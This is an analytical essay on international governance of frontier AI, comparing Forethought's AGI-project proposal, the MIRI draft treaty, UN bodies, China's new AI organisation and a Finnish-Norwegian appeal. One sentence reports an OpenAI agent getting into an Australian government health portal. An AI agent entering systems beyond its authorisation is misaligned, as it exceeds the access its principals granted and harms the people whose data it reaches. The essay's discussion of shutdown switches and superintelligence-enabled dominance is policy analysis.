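Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant human experts. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan, China, other governments and very large companies could become ordinary members by buying shares.

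Members would promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would divide its shares as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserve for all countries "in good standing" | 10% |
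| On sale in stages to other members, including companies | 23% |

Countries would vote according to their shares, and companies would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include the choice of developer, limits on the values that developers give the AI, the release of a model and changes to the treaty. In the main proposal, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

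The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founders' separate approval, and without it the allies might have little power. If companies bought all the shares on sale, countries would own only 77% of the equity. The American 52% would then be 67.5% of the voting shares, enough to pass a major decision alone if the treaty counted only those shares. Even with every share counted, the nine founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds, so they could pass a major decision without other votes.

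Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the proposal's core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. To stop the United States from taking over, half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

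A board of governors would represent countries with more than 1% of the investment. Forethought expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. One percent of that is $10 billion, which few countries outside the founding group could easily pay for a seat.

Countries that never joined could be "in good standing" if they trained no model above the limit without permission and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and part of the 10% reserve. The project would divide half of the reserve equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with about 18% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9% of the equity, and most countries would receive less than 0.1%. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits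 of membership, so a non-member's shares would probably bring it profits but no vote.

Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and to give outsiders a "fair share" of resources that AI makes valuable. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one nation deciding everything. Forethought also describes most of the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and doesn't plan to pursue this line of research. The main proposal includes a warning that its specifics are almost certainly wrong. The vote shares are best read as an illustration, although a negotiator who wanted firm American control would probably start with similar shares.

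### Why the project might become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reasoning behind several of these choices. If developers learn how to make AGI follow instructions reliably, somebody must choose the instructions, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, it could quickly produce superintelligence. That might allow the project to automate almost the whole economy, build an army very fast, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide what happened to the world next, including whether to hand power back.

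Forethought calls this speculative. The argument depends on progress being fast, lasting long enough, and staying largely inside one project without competitors soon catching up. A private company would be the least likely to end up ruling, because its government could take control of it. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would find it harder to restrain a coalition, which would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. So the feature that protects the founders from the United States would also make the group harder for outsiders to resist.

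If the project might become a government, its first constitution matters a great deal, and Forethought doubts that anyone can write a good one in advance. It therefore wants the initial terms to be temporary, then replaced with better ones after more thought and help from AGI. The draft treaty requires definitive arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought also wants fixed voting shares. If votes were allocated by population, a country could seize power after AGI by rapidly creating digital citizens or raising children with robots.

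It argues for a coalition of democracies over a global democracy, partly because the United States would not accept the latter. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one. The nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, and a logarithmic scale is a strange way to count people because it makes leaving out more than seven billion of them look like a small matter.

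The time limit is also weakest in the case that worries Forethought most. If superintelligence came soon after AGI, the interim votes could apply throughout the years in which the project gained its power, and by the end nobody outside could force it to negotiate. The founders could also postpone the deadline, because their own votes would be enough to change the treaty. The United States gave up its majority in a satellite organisation in the 1970s, but it might behave very differently if the organisation ran the world.

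### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues don't want anyone to build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think might take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Their draft, published in November 2025, sets limits on the number of operations used in training.

- Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
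- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance notice, written approval and monitoring.
- A run below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

Developers could also add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to models that existed before the agreement. The main limit is about a third of what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, and a thousandth of Forethought's threshold. The draft also restricts research on better methods, because they achieve the same results with less computing.

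To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner just under the registration threshold could not easily train a prohibited model in secret.

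An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, so each country would have a veto. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits, and either country could block its decisions. According to the draft, this structure reflects geopolitical realities, and an agreement is easier to adapt if few parties have to approve changes.

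Other parties would accept the same restrictions and have much less say. A Brazilian laboratory that planned a run of 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site at the Brazilian facility, unless it qualified for an exemption such as the one for medical technology. Brazil could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect once the Council agreed to it, whether or not Brazil did.

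The United States and China would not have to trust each other or the technical body, because each would run its own verification with its intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learned. But a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need both countries' consent, so either could block one on its own territory, and the other would have to decide what the refusal meant.

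### Joining, refusing and leaving the MIRI agreement

None of the draft's fifteen articles is about accession. An appendix describes one possible path to the full agreement, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China. The two countries would then exchange information about their most powerful systems and data centres, and other states could publish similar information in the same format. Binding limits would come later, followed by the full agreement. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to open in September 2026 resembles an early step on this path.

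Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join a coalition that the two leading powers support, especially once governments understand the danger. Members could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, which gives other states a reason to sign. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The Council could add members, and Scher and colleagues expect admission to depend on bargaining power.

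States that refused would first lose access to technology. Members would normally deny them AI chips and chipmaking machines, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. These states could still rent monitored computing power abroad, although members could withdraw that access too.

The draft would permit "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence. Members should ordinarily try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that they could sabotage the work through computer networks, seize chips or bomb data centres. They would have to act proportionately, limit harm to civilians, publish their reasons, stop when the threat ended and annex no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

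These powers could be used against states that are not building superintelligence. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, and it allows Protective Actions against states that never signed. A non-member that trained an ordinary model with as much computing power as DeepSeek-V3 used could therefore become a target. The Council would review each action afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

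A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and would remain subject to Protective Actions. The agreement has no end date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions when researchers have a multi-year record of solving control problems and governments can prevent misuse, but it leaves the exact conditions open.

In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

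### Whether outsiders could hold a club to its promises

| | Chips for Peace | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and democratic allies as the core; open to most states that accept the terms | Nine founding democracies; others may buy shares | US and China as leaders; almost all other states in time |
| Decisions | Negotiated standards; no voting rule | Votes by equity, 52% for the US; two-thirds for major decisions | Consensus of the Executive Council |
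| Whom it binds | Members, through their own laws | Members; non-members that want to stay in good standing | Members; in practice non-members too, under threat of force |
| Promise to outsiders | Benefits mainly for those that join | Access to models, trade, a share of profits, respect for sovereignty | Protection from superintelligence; supervised use of chips for those that join |
| How outsiders could enforce it | No procedure | No procedure; founders can use the shutdown switches | No procedure for non-members; members can raise disputes with the Council |
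| End | None set | New terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 | Unlimited, until the danger has passed |

None of the designs gives non-members a court, a vote or a machine they could switch off. O'Keefe would involve likely recipients of benefits from the start and let them take the lead in saying which benefits they want. That gives them some bargaining power before they join, when they can still refuse, but less once their hospitals and ministries depend on the club's models. He acknowledged that some in the Global South feel the IAEA's benefit programmes have fallen short, and that arms-control bodies have often been short of money. A club could break its promise to share benefits just by underfunding the work.

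Forethought's proposal would give countries outside the project a longer list of promises, but the project would decide by a two-thirds vote which of them were in good standing and still deserved those promises. It could amend the treaty by the same majority. In 2025, Forethought asked whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage, and left the question for future work. The switches and divided weights in the 2026 proposal would partly solve this problem for the founders. Other countries would have to rely on the project's interest in keeping them content. The project would have that interest because a frightened government might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack a data centre. This is a real incentive, but it favours countries that can do more harm over countries such as Malawi. Forethought itself singles out non-members with nuclear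 weapons as states that the project shouldn't dominate too heavily.

Scher and colleagues offer non-members few promises. The most valuable is that nobody will build superintelligence, but non-members could not stop the United States and China if the two agreed to relax the limits or build it together. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because they think it would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built, with little public oversight. They also think a halt would leave time to design better institutions.

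They also mention that the United States and China could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if either of them withdrew. This would give other countries physical leverage over the two leaders, but the idea was meant to deter withdrawal, not to protect outsiders' rights. They left it out of the draft to keep the draft's deterrents to a minimum.

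## The case for a body open to every state

Under all three designs, non-members would depend on the members' goodwill. Supporters of a universal body want every state to have a vote before anybody writes the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD (2025), warned that most developing countries have a large stake in AI but little influence over its direction.

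The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group formed in 2023, makes the fullest version of the argument in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It gives two reasons for a global approach. The first is fairness, since AI affects everyone but few people have had a part in decisions about it. The second is that rules covering only some countries and companies don't work, because the others can cut corners and an accident that begins in one country may do damage in another.

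The argument from effectiveness directly challenges supporters of clubs, but it is only half convincing. The experts themselves noted that any given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. A club that holds the chips will therefore struggle to control what today's models can do, because many more countries will soon be able to afford an equivalent. It may keep control of the most advanced systems for longer. The argument is strong for harms that cheap systems can cause, such as fraud and deepfakes, but for some years at least it is weaker for the catastrophe that Amodei and the MIRI researchers fear.

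### How many countries take part in the existing groups

The advisory body picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states had taken part in each. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none.

According to the full report, which the United Nations published in 2024, the sample for the experts' count consisted of the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly advanced economies), a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. A country did not count as a participant just because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. The 118 countries were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

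| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The figure of seven is close to meaningless because the sample included a G7 statement, so only the seven G7 countries could have taken part in every initiative. The figure of 118 is sounder because leaving out that statement would not change it. Every G7 country also took part in the other six initiatives.

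The count of 118 countries depends on the experts' decision to sample groups with limited membership. They left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, so a country among the 118 may well have worked on AI elsewhere. A government could also often count as taking part just by signing a declaration that others had drafted.

The experts expected their survey to go out of date within months, and two newer groups suggest how far it has. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 29 founding members. At least four of them (China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia) belong to the G20, so they were not among the 118 countries that the survey found in no group. If all the other 25 were, counting this organisation would cut that number to 93. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner,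 Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that ten new partners, including El Salvador and Panama, joined Pax Silica in June and brought it to 24 signatories. Counting those two and Qatar would lower the number to about 90. The declarations of later safety summits would probably lower it further.

Fewer countries are left out than in 2024, but many of the newcomers have joined a group led by either Washington or Beijing. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica in June, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement, so the coalition now has at least a loose tie to every chokepoint.

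### What share of the world's people the clubs include

The UN's population estimates for 2025 give a world total of about 8.2 billion people, and the main groups compare as follows.

| Group | People (millions) | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | 790 | 9.6% |
| United States and China | 1,760 | 21% |
| Ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration | 2,110 | 26% |
| The same ten without India | 650 | 8% |

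Counting every EU country with the G7 would raise the group's share to between 12% and 13%. The San Francisco total may also have grown. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the American official in charge expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration a week after the others. The three countries would add about one percentage point.

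The San Francisco group looks more representative on these figures than the G7, or even than the United States and China together. But more than two-thirds of its people live in India, which is only one of its ten signatories. The declaration, as reprinted by Tulsa Today, commits the signatories to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Each government keeps its own policies, so India gets no vote on American export controls. If India left, the group would lose those people but almost none of its control over chips. The Netherlands, with about 0.2% of the world's people, matters far more to that control.

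A state has influence when it can block a decision, when it helps to write the first draft, or when the others need something it has. A large population gives it none of these unless the group's rules provide for it. If the group's members contain a large share of the world's population, that shows at most how many people have a government in the group, and some of those governments never consulted their people.

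### What countries lose by being left out

One loss from leaving states out is that the rules are designed for other countries' problems. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western countries and companies dominate the writing of AI rules and often ignore conditions elsewhere. They compare the EU's AI Act with the African Union's 2024 strategy. The European law sorts AI systems by how dangerous their uses are. The African strategy names four main kinds of risk. One is environmental damage, including electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies. Another is harm to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. A government that copied the European law would get a careful ranking of uses but much less help with these risks.

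Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, found a similar pattern across fifteen AI institutions and agreements. They scored each from 0 to 2 on how much it emphasised closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Of the eight led by Western states, six scored 0 and two scored 1. The UN's panel and dialogue, UNESCO's recommendation and the African Union's strategy all scored 2. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the scores are their own judgements. The result is still easy to believe, because the G7 countries have little reason to negotiate over computing capacity and training that they already have.

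Outsiders also lack secure access to the technology. The American order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June showed how quickly a government can withdraw access. Joining a club only partly solves this problem. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories have been seeking reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Guterres has called for guaranteed access for developing countries, but the UN has no frontier model to offer them. A universal body could help only if the countries that host the developers agreed to be bound by it.

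Some damage also leaves the victim without a good remedy. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. Australia is a rich country and a close American ally, and it belongs to both Pax Silica and the network of AI safety institutes. But it has no frontier laboratory, and neither membership gives it a vote on how OpenAI tests its agents or a right to inspect the company. It can apply its own law and complain to Washington, where officials will probably listen, but a poor country with fewer friends there could expect less attention.

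The case shows that rich countries, as well as poor ones, can have to live with the results of decisions about frontier AI that others make. It is weaker evidence that a universal body is the remedy. The advisory body proposed that governments voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents at a UN forum, which might have warned other countries but would not have compensated anybody. Australia might get inspection rights or compensation sooner through a direct agreement with the United States. Most countries could not negotiate such an agreement, so a common rule on liability would be worth more to them.

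### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly has set up two of the bodies the experts recommended. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel, has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and a review. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carried the UN's announcement. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel produced its preliminary report in three months and made no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought these would politicise its evidence.

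The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) quotes a figure of 170 countries represented, from Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the meeting's co-chairs. All 193 had a right to attend, and probably 170 did, about six times as many as went to Bletchley.

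The two bodies give outsider states two things they had lacked: a regular chance to question Washington and Beijing, and evidence that neither government controls. At a discussion organised by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, more than one participant called the Geneva talks the first genuine chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser to stress economic growth and the adoption of AI.

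Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules. The advisory body had not asked for a body that could, and it reported from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for international monitoring and enforcement of AI. It had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but the Assembly has so far approved only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's mandate runs for three years.

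Money is also short. The experts estimate that helping poorer countries build skills, data and computing power would cost between $350 million and $1 billion a year. The higher figure is a tenth of what a seat on the board of Forethought's AGI project might cost. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports development work of every kind, received $57.7 million in 2023. When the dialogue met, a proposed UN fund for AI still had to wait for the Assembly's next session.

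### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation in July 2025 and launched it a year later in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South's call, and Guterres, who attended, described it as a natural development of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. None of the founding members is Western. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

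Press reports name eleven founders: those six plus China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Together they have about 29% of the world's people, already more than the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Without China, their share is about 12%.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's known powers are modest. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. The article mentions no power to inspect a laboratory or bind a member. China made the most concrete offer at the launch, 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported.

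Whether this is a universal body depends first on who may join. Shortly before the signing, Guey and colleagues described a design open to any sovereign state, whatever its values or political system. They argued that no other standing organisation combined such openness with a focus on development. Even with only 29 members, the organisation is universal in form if the final agreement lets every state join by right, but it is selective if the founders can turn applicants away, even if they admit most of them.

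Who makes the decisions matters just as much. Guey and colleagues scored each institution out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Chinese proposal scored one, while most of the Western-led bodies scored three or more. The July agreement has since supplied a charter and a list of founders. The harder questions are who pays and whether other members could outvote China on something it cared about, such as a safety rule for Chinese laboratories. The United States held a majority in Intelsat at first and gave it up under rules it had signed. China could do something similar, but an organisation it proposed, launched and houses in Shanghai would need clear voting rules to persuade sceptics.

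Participants at the Brookings discussion said it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing AI models that anyone can download. They also said few African states had taken part. Only ten of the 54 did, though that is a larger share than the six that took part in any of the initiatives in the advisory body's sample.

Beijing has an interest in the contrast with American coalitions. VOA reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the San Francisco Declaration in November, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Kazakhstan, at least, has joined both sides, entering Pax Silica three weeks before it became a founding member of the Chinese organisation.

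### Slowness, vetoes and unrepresentative governments

The most common objection to universal bodies is that they are too slow, and some of their leaders agree. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". She also said that governments need not wait for a common framework before protecting children from AI, and that groups of countries could move first.

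The UN can set up a forum quickly. The panel and the dialogue both went from a resolution to a first result in about a year. Binding rules take much longer, and a limit on frontier training would have to be binding. The advisory body accepted that selective groups were understandable early on, while governments were still experimenting, but wanted wider representation as the field matured. If Amodei is right about how little time is left, wider representation may come too late.

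Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance premature and favors the existing mixture of institutions. That is a good argument against giving one agency all the work, but it doesn't show that the institutions sharing it should be closed to most countries. A universal body could set a few minimum rules and leave technical standards to specialists.

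Vetoes are a harder problem to solve. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot impose a limit on training. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can block it. A binding UN limit on frontier AI would therefore need the consent of the same two countries that any effective club would need. Going through the UN would still give other countries a vote on the text, but it would also give Britain, France and Russia vetoes unrelated to their importance in AI, while no country in Africa or Latin America would have one.

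The objection about representation is the most serious, because being representative is the universal body's main claim. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with 1.46 billion. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority with less than a tenth of the world's people, roughly the same share as the G7. In practice states don't divide by population when they vote, but a majority of states can still represent far less than a majority of people.

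Many governments also hold no free elections, and a delegation may want AI mainly to watch its country's citizens. Even governments with better motives have their own priorities. In the written submissions before Geneva, governments were the only group that ranked building capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is weak evidence about what citizens want, because the people who write to the UN don't represent the public. But it does suggest that a vote of governments could neglect the danger that supporters of clubs care about most.

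The UN can be selective as well. Its new AI for Good Global Commission brings together about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives, with no seats for civil society.

The objection that some governments are unelected also applies to small clubs. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, and any pact between the two leading powers would include China. A Malawian whose government represents her badly at the UN has no government to represent her in the G7. The objection is a reason not to treat a vote of states as the voice of humanity, and perhaps to add elected legislators or citizens' panels, but it is not a reason to prefer a vote of fewer states.

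### What happened to the common heritage of mankind

A body open to every state already has a mandate to act for humanity in managing deep-seabed minerals. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed beyond national waters should belong to everyone. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea called this area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and declared the rights to the minerals "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, which began work in Jamaica in 1994. Every party to the convention is automatically a member, and there are now about 170.

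The Authority's rules give poorer countries a chance to mine as well as a seat. Under the basic system, a company or state that wants to explore must propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority gives the applicant one half and reserves the other for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise.

The voting rules of its 36-member Council also protect several interests. If the members cannot reach consensus, most major decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any of four chambers can block them. The largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters of the minerals each form a chamber with four seats. The developing countries elected to the remaining seats form the fourth. Three of the four large consumers can therefore stop a decision, and so can a majority of the developing countries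 in the fourth chamber.

This protects weaker states much better than any of the three AI designs. A similar AI council could put the states with frontier laboratories in one chamber, those with chokepoints in another and the rest in a third. Any chamber could then block a rule, but a dangerous training run could continue while the chambers argued.

The Authority's results are less encouraging. It has issued about 30 contracts for exploration, but by mid-2025 it had not finished the rules for commercial mining, so there were no profits for humanity to share. Some of the reserved sites have gone to subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. The delay did little harm, since nobody was ready to mine at a profit and many scientists wanted more time to study the damage mining could cause. Each year without rules matters more for AI, because developers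 haven't waited for a treaty.

The United States never joined. President Ronald Reagan rejected the 1982 terms, partly because they could have forced companies to share their technology. In 1994 the United States and other governments agreed to drop the compulsory transfers and limits on production, and to guarantee the world's largest economy a seat on the Council if it joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under American law, including for the international seabed, and within days a subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for one. The Authority could object, but it had no means of stopping the United States.

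A universal body should have been easier to agree on for seabed mining than for AI, because the minerals lie outside every country's territory. Frontier AI belongs mostly to American companies in American data centres, so a universal AI body would ask the United States to give up control of something it already has. Even a president who agreed would need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The United States signed the revised seabed terms in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on them.

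## The case for starting small and admitting others later

A third position combines parts of both: a few states would write the first rules quickly, and others would join later on terms the founders had stated in advance. Naím and O'Keefe both wanted their small groups to be open in roughly this way. The position depends on the founders keeping their word. It also depends on whether the states that join get a vote on the rules or only accept them.

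### What the founders gain by going first

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a group can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with its keenest members and admitting the others gradually than by starting with everyone. In an invented example, seven states have to decide how strict a rule on testing AI models should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferences are 10, 9, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and each wants a rule as close as possible to its own number. If all seven decide by majority vote, they settle on 5, the middle preference, but if the three strictest states start alone, they settle on 9.

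Suppose the other four then join, perhaps to get access to chips. What happens to the rule depends on the votes they receive.

- If a simple majority can change the rule, it falls back to 5, and the founders have gained only some time.
- If a change needs five votes out of seven, the newcomers must win over the state that prefers 8. That state would accept only a rule between 7 and 9, so the newcomers can get the rule down to just above 7.
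- If a change needs everyone's consent, the rule stays at 9.

The founders' advantage lasts only while newcomers can't undo it. Founders who care about safety therefore have a legitimate reason to deny late joiners a vote. But the same voting rules would also protect founders who had set the standard to suit their own companies.

### Arguments for bringing others in early

Adan set out the arguments for and against starting small in an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023. She gave the familiar reasons for a small start, speed and simplicity, and added that rules made by a few states often spread to others. Many countries took ideas from the EU's data protection law, and a minimum tax on large companies, first discussed in the OECD and the G20, eventually involved more than 130 countries.

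Neither example shows that countries outside the original group had a say. A government that copied the European law could choose which parts to copy, but it had no vote on the original law.

Her case for early inclusion starts from the spread of the technology to more countries, because a single careless country is enough to cause some of the dangers. Her example is biological design tools, AI programs that could help someone make a biological weapon. They need little computing power, so a club that controls the chips could not rely on that to stop them. If one country fails to stop a dangerous tool from being published, people everywhere can download it.

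She also thinks that countries that take part from the beginning are more likely to stay committed, and that an early draft may contain features that are hard to remove later. A first text devoted to stopping the spread of technology, for example, might look to a developing country like a plan to keep it poor. Early talks would also benefit from the experience of countries where people label AI training data, or where officials have faced problems that are rare in rich countries. She also thinks it is wrong in itself to leave most of the world out of decisions that will affect it deeply.

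Adan also warned that excluded countries might turn to a rival coalition, and pointed to an AI study group that China had announced within the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization three years later fits her warning, although China might well have founded it anyway.

Her historical evidence is weaker. She suggested that two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, faltered because they had left others out. But the first collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, and the European Parliament voted down the second in 2012 by 478 to 39. Both failed mainly because of opposition inside the group. Campaigners against both agreements did complain about secrecy, which supports a narrower claim that closed negotiations arouse suspicion at home as well as abroad.

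### The call from Finland and Norway

Some smaller states have tried to start the process themselves. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal drafted with a few allies and left open for other leaders to endorse. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at its launch. They came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission.

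The signatories represent 20 countries, fewer than the number of signatures, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, incorrectly gave the number of countries as 22. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* incorrectly described Singapore as the only Asian country involved, although Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the Emirates were too.

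The launch list did not include France, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or South Korea. France is easily mistaken for one of the launch countries because President Emmanuel Macron argued for stronger controls at the UN that week and France signed a different declaration in November. The 20 countries on the list have about 500 million people, or 6% of the world's population, by UN estimates. Only the Netherlands among them holds a chokepoint in chip production.

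The leaders asked companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. Their most ambitious request was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

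A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, at which a model needs extra precautions. Unlike the FLOP limits in the MIRI draft, it depends on what a model can do, not on how much computing went into it. It is therefore more relevant to the danger but harder to enforce in advance, since nobody can be sure what a model can do until developers have trained and tested it. Even then, the proposed institution would only bring governments together. The call does not mention any power to stop a training run.

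Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A 2023 survey cited by Natorski had already mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. The backing of 20 governments was new, and so was the division of labour they suggested, in which a small group wrote the appeal but all UN members would design the institution. States outside that group would then have a vote before any rule existed.

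The appeal leaves nearly all the work to governments. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the appeal creates no agency, sets no thresholds and is not binding. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described it as urging binding safety measures. That description fits the appeal's demand for mandatory testing but overstates its request for an institution, since it only asks governments to explore creating one. Secretary-General Guterres repeated that request when he welcomed the appeal, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

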